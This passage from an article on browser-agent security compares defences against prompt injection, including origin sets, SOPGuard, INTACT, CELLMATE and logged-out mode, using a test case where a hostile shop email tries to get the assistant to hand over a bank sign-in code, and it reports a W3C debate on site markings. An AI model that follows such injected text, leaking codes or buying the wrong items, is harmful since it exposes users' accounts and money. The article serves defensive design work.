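A logged-out mode goes further and starts the assistant without any signed-in accounts. OpenAI's Atlas browser offered this mode for its agent before it closed in August 2026. Playwright, a Microsoft tool that many developers use to let an assistant control a browser, starts each new session without cookies unless the developer loads some. Working logged out suits tasks such as comparing prices or reading the news. The assistant can still leak anything the user put in the request, and if it runs on the user's own computer, it may still be able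 to contact programs and devices on the local network.

One participant in the W3C discussion suggested a compromise. At the start of a task, the user would confirm which accounts, such as Gmail, the assistant may use, and the browser would log it out of everything else. The user would make one decision, before any hostile page could influence the assistant.

### A transfer that the user wants

People want assistants partly because they can carry information from one site to another, so blocking all such transfers would be easy but would make assistants less useful. The coffee order tests each defence on two transfers: the discount code, which the user wants the shop to have, and the bank's sign-in code, which a hostile shop asks for.

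| Defence | Discount code from the mail | Bank's sign-in code from the mail |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's two origin sets | Allowed, if the mail site is readable and the shop writable | Allowed by the sets, though the critic might object |
| SOPGuard | Asks the user | Asks the user, naming the same two origins |
| INTACT | Can't copy it, so the user has to supply the code | Can't copy it |
| CELLMATE | Allowed, if the policies cover reading mail and placing the order | Allowed by the same policies |
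| Separate profile | Allowed, if the profile is signed in to the mail | Allowed |
| Logged-out mode | Can't read the mail | Can't read the mail |

In every row, the two codes get nearly the same treatment. Both come from the mail site and go to the shop, so a rule that considers only origins can't separate them. Chrome's critic might tell them apart, but it receives only metadata, and entering a code in an order form fits the user's request.

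If SOPGuard's labels also recorded who sent each email, SOPGuard could detect that the discount code came from the shop and was going back to it. That transfer gives the shop no new information, so it needs no warning. The bank's code would still trigger a warning, which would be easier to notice if the user no longer saw one for every discount code. The mail site would have to verify senders, because otherwise the shop could send messages in somebody else's name.

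Another approach is to allow only actions that the user can easily correct. Meng and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the assistant to read a shopping list in Gmail and add the items to an Amazon basket. If the policies let the assistant change the basket but not place orders, a hostile email can still make it add the wrong items, but the user sees them before paying.

The patient's question about recipes is easier to handle because the answer goes only to the patient. SOPGuard wouldn't need to prompt for permission, since the assistant writes nothing into a page, and Chrome could put both sites in its read-only set. INTACT would have trouble with the question because its planner can't compare the text of different elements.

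These defences could also work together. A browser could choose the sites and accounts at the start of a task, forbid unnecessary actions on them, and ask the user about any text that would still cross between origins. The user would get fewer warnings than with SOPGuard alone, because some transfers could no longer happen.

### What websites should contribute

Verified senders and agent sitemaps both need websites' help, and participants in the W3C discussion disagreed about how far a browser should rely on it. Suggestions included letting sites mark sensitive or untrusted parts of their pages for assistants, and letting a site refuse text that an assistant had read elsewhere, such as on Reddit. One of the organisers preferred the reverse, a rule that keeps the user's information from reaching a particular site.

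The argument for such markings is that they would help defenders more than attackers, because a defender has to protect every piece of sensitive content, while an attacker needs to find only one and can do that without help.

The main objection was that a browser can't tell honest markings from dishonest ones. A shop could mark its real price as unsafe and offer assistants a "safe" button with a higher price. A publisher that doesn't want assistants on its site could mark its articles as untrusted and its advertisements as trusted. An assistant for a disabled user might have to ignore a marking to do its job. Some participants also worried that sites could produce endless warnings with a marking that makes the browser consult the user.

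Markings that only keep assistants away from content seem safer than markings that tell them to trust it. One participant argued that the first kind weren't a problem, but another replied that a site could still use them to hide the information the user had asked for. A browser could tell the user what the site had withheld and let the user override the marking, but this would give the user another decision to make.

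CELLMATE gives websites a large role, on the grounds that they know what their requests do and want to protect their customers. Iqbal doubts that enough websites would take part, because they have been slow to adopt even established protections. INTACT therefore works without their cooperation. For the same reason, a browser needs its own limits for sites that publish no policies, and it shouldn't let any site's policies loosen those limits. The recipe site could then forbid assistants to post comments, but it couldn't allow them to open the clinic's letter.

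The participants also disagreed about how much fixed limits can achieve. One wanted to start with a firm outer boundary, such as the set of sites where an assistant may act for a given request, and expected this to remove much of the danger. Another pointed out that a shop inside the boundary can still persuade the assistant to buy a slightly more expensive product. A sales trick that works on one copy of an assistant may work on every copy, whereas people differ in which tricks work on them. The first participant considered this a separate problem, and less frightening than a shop that can read the user's email.
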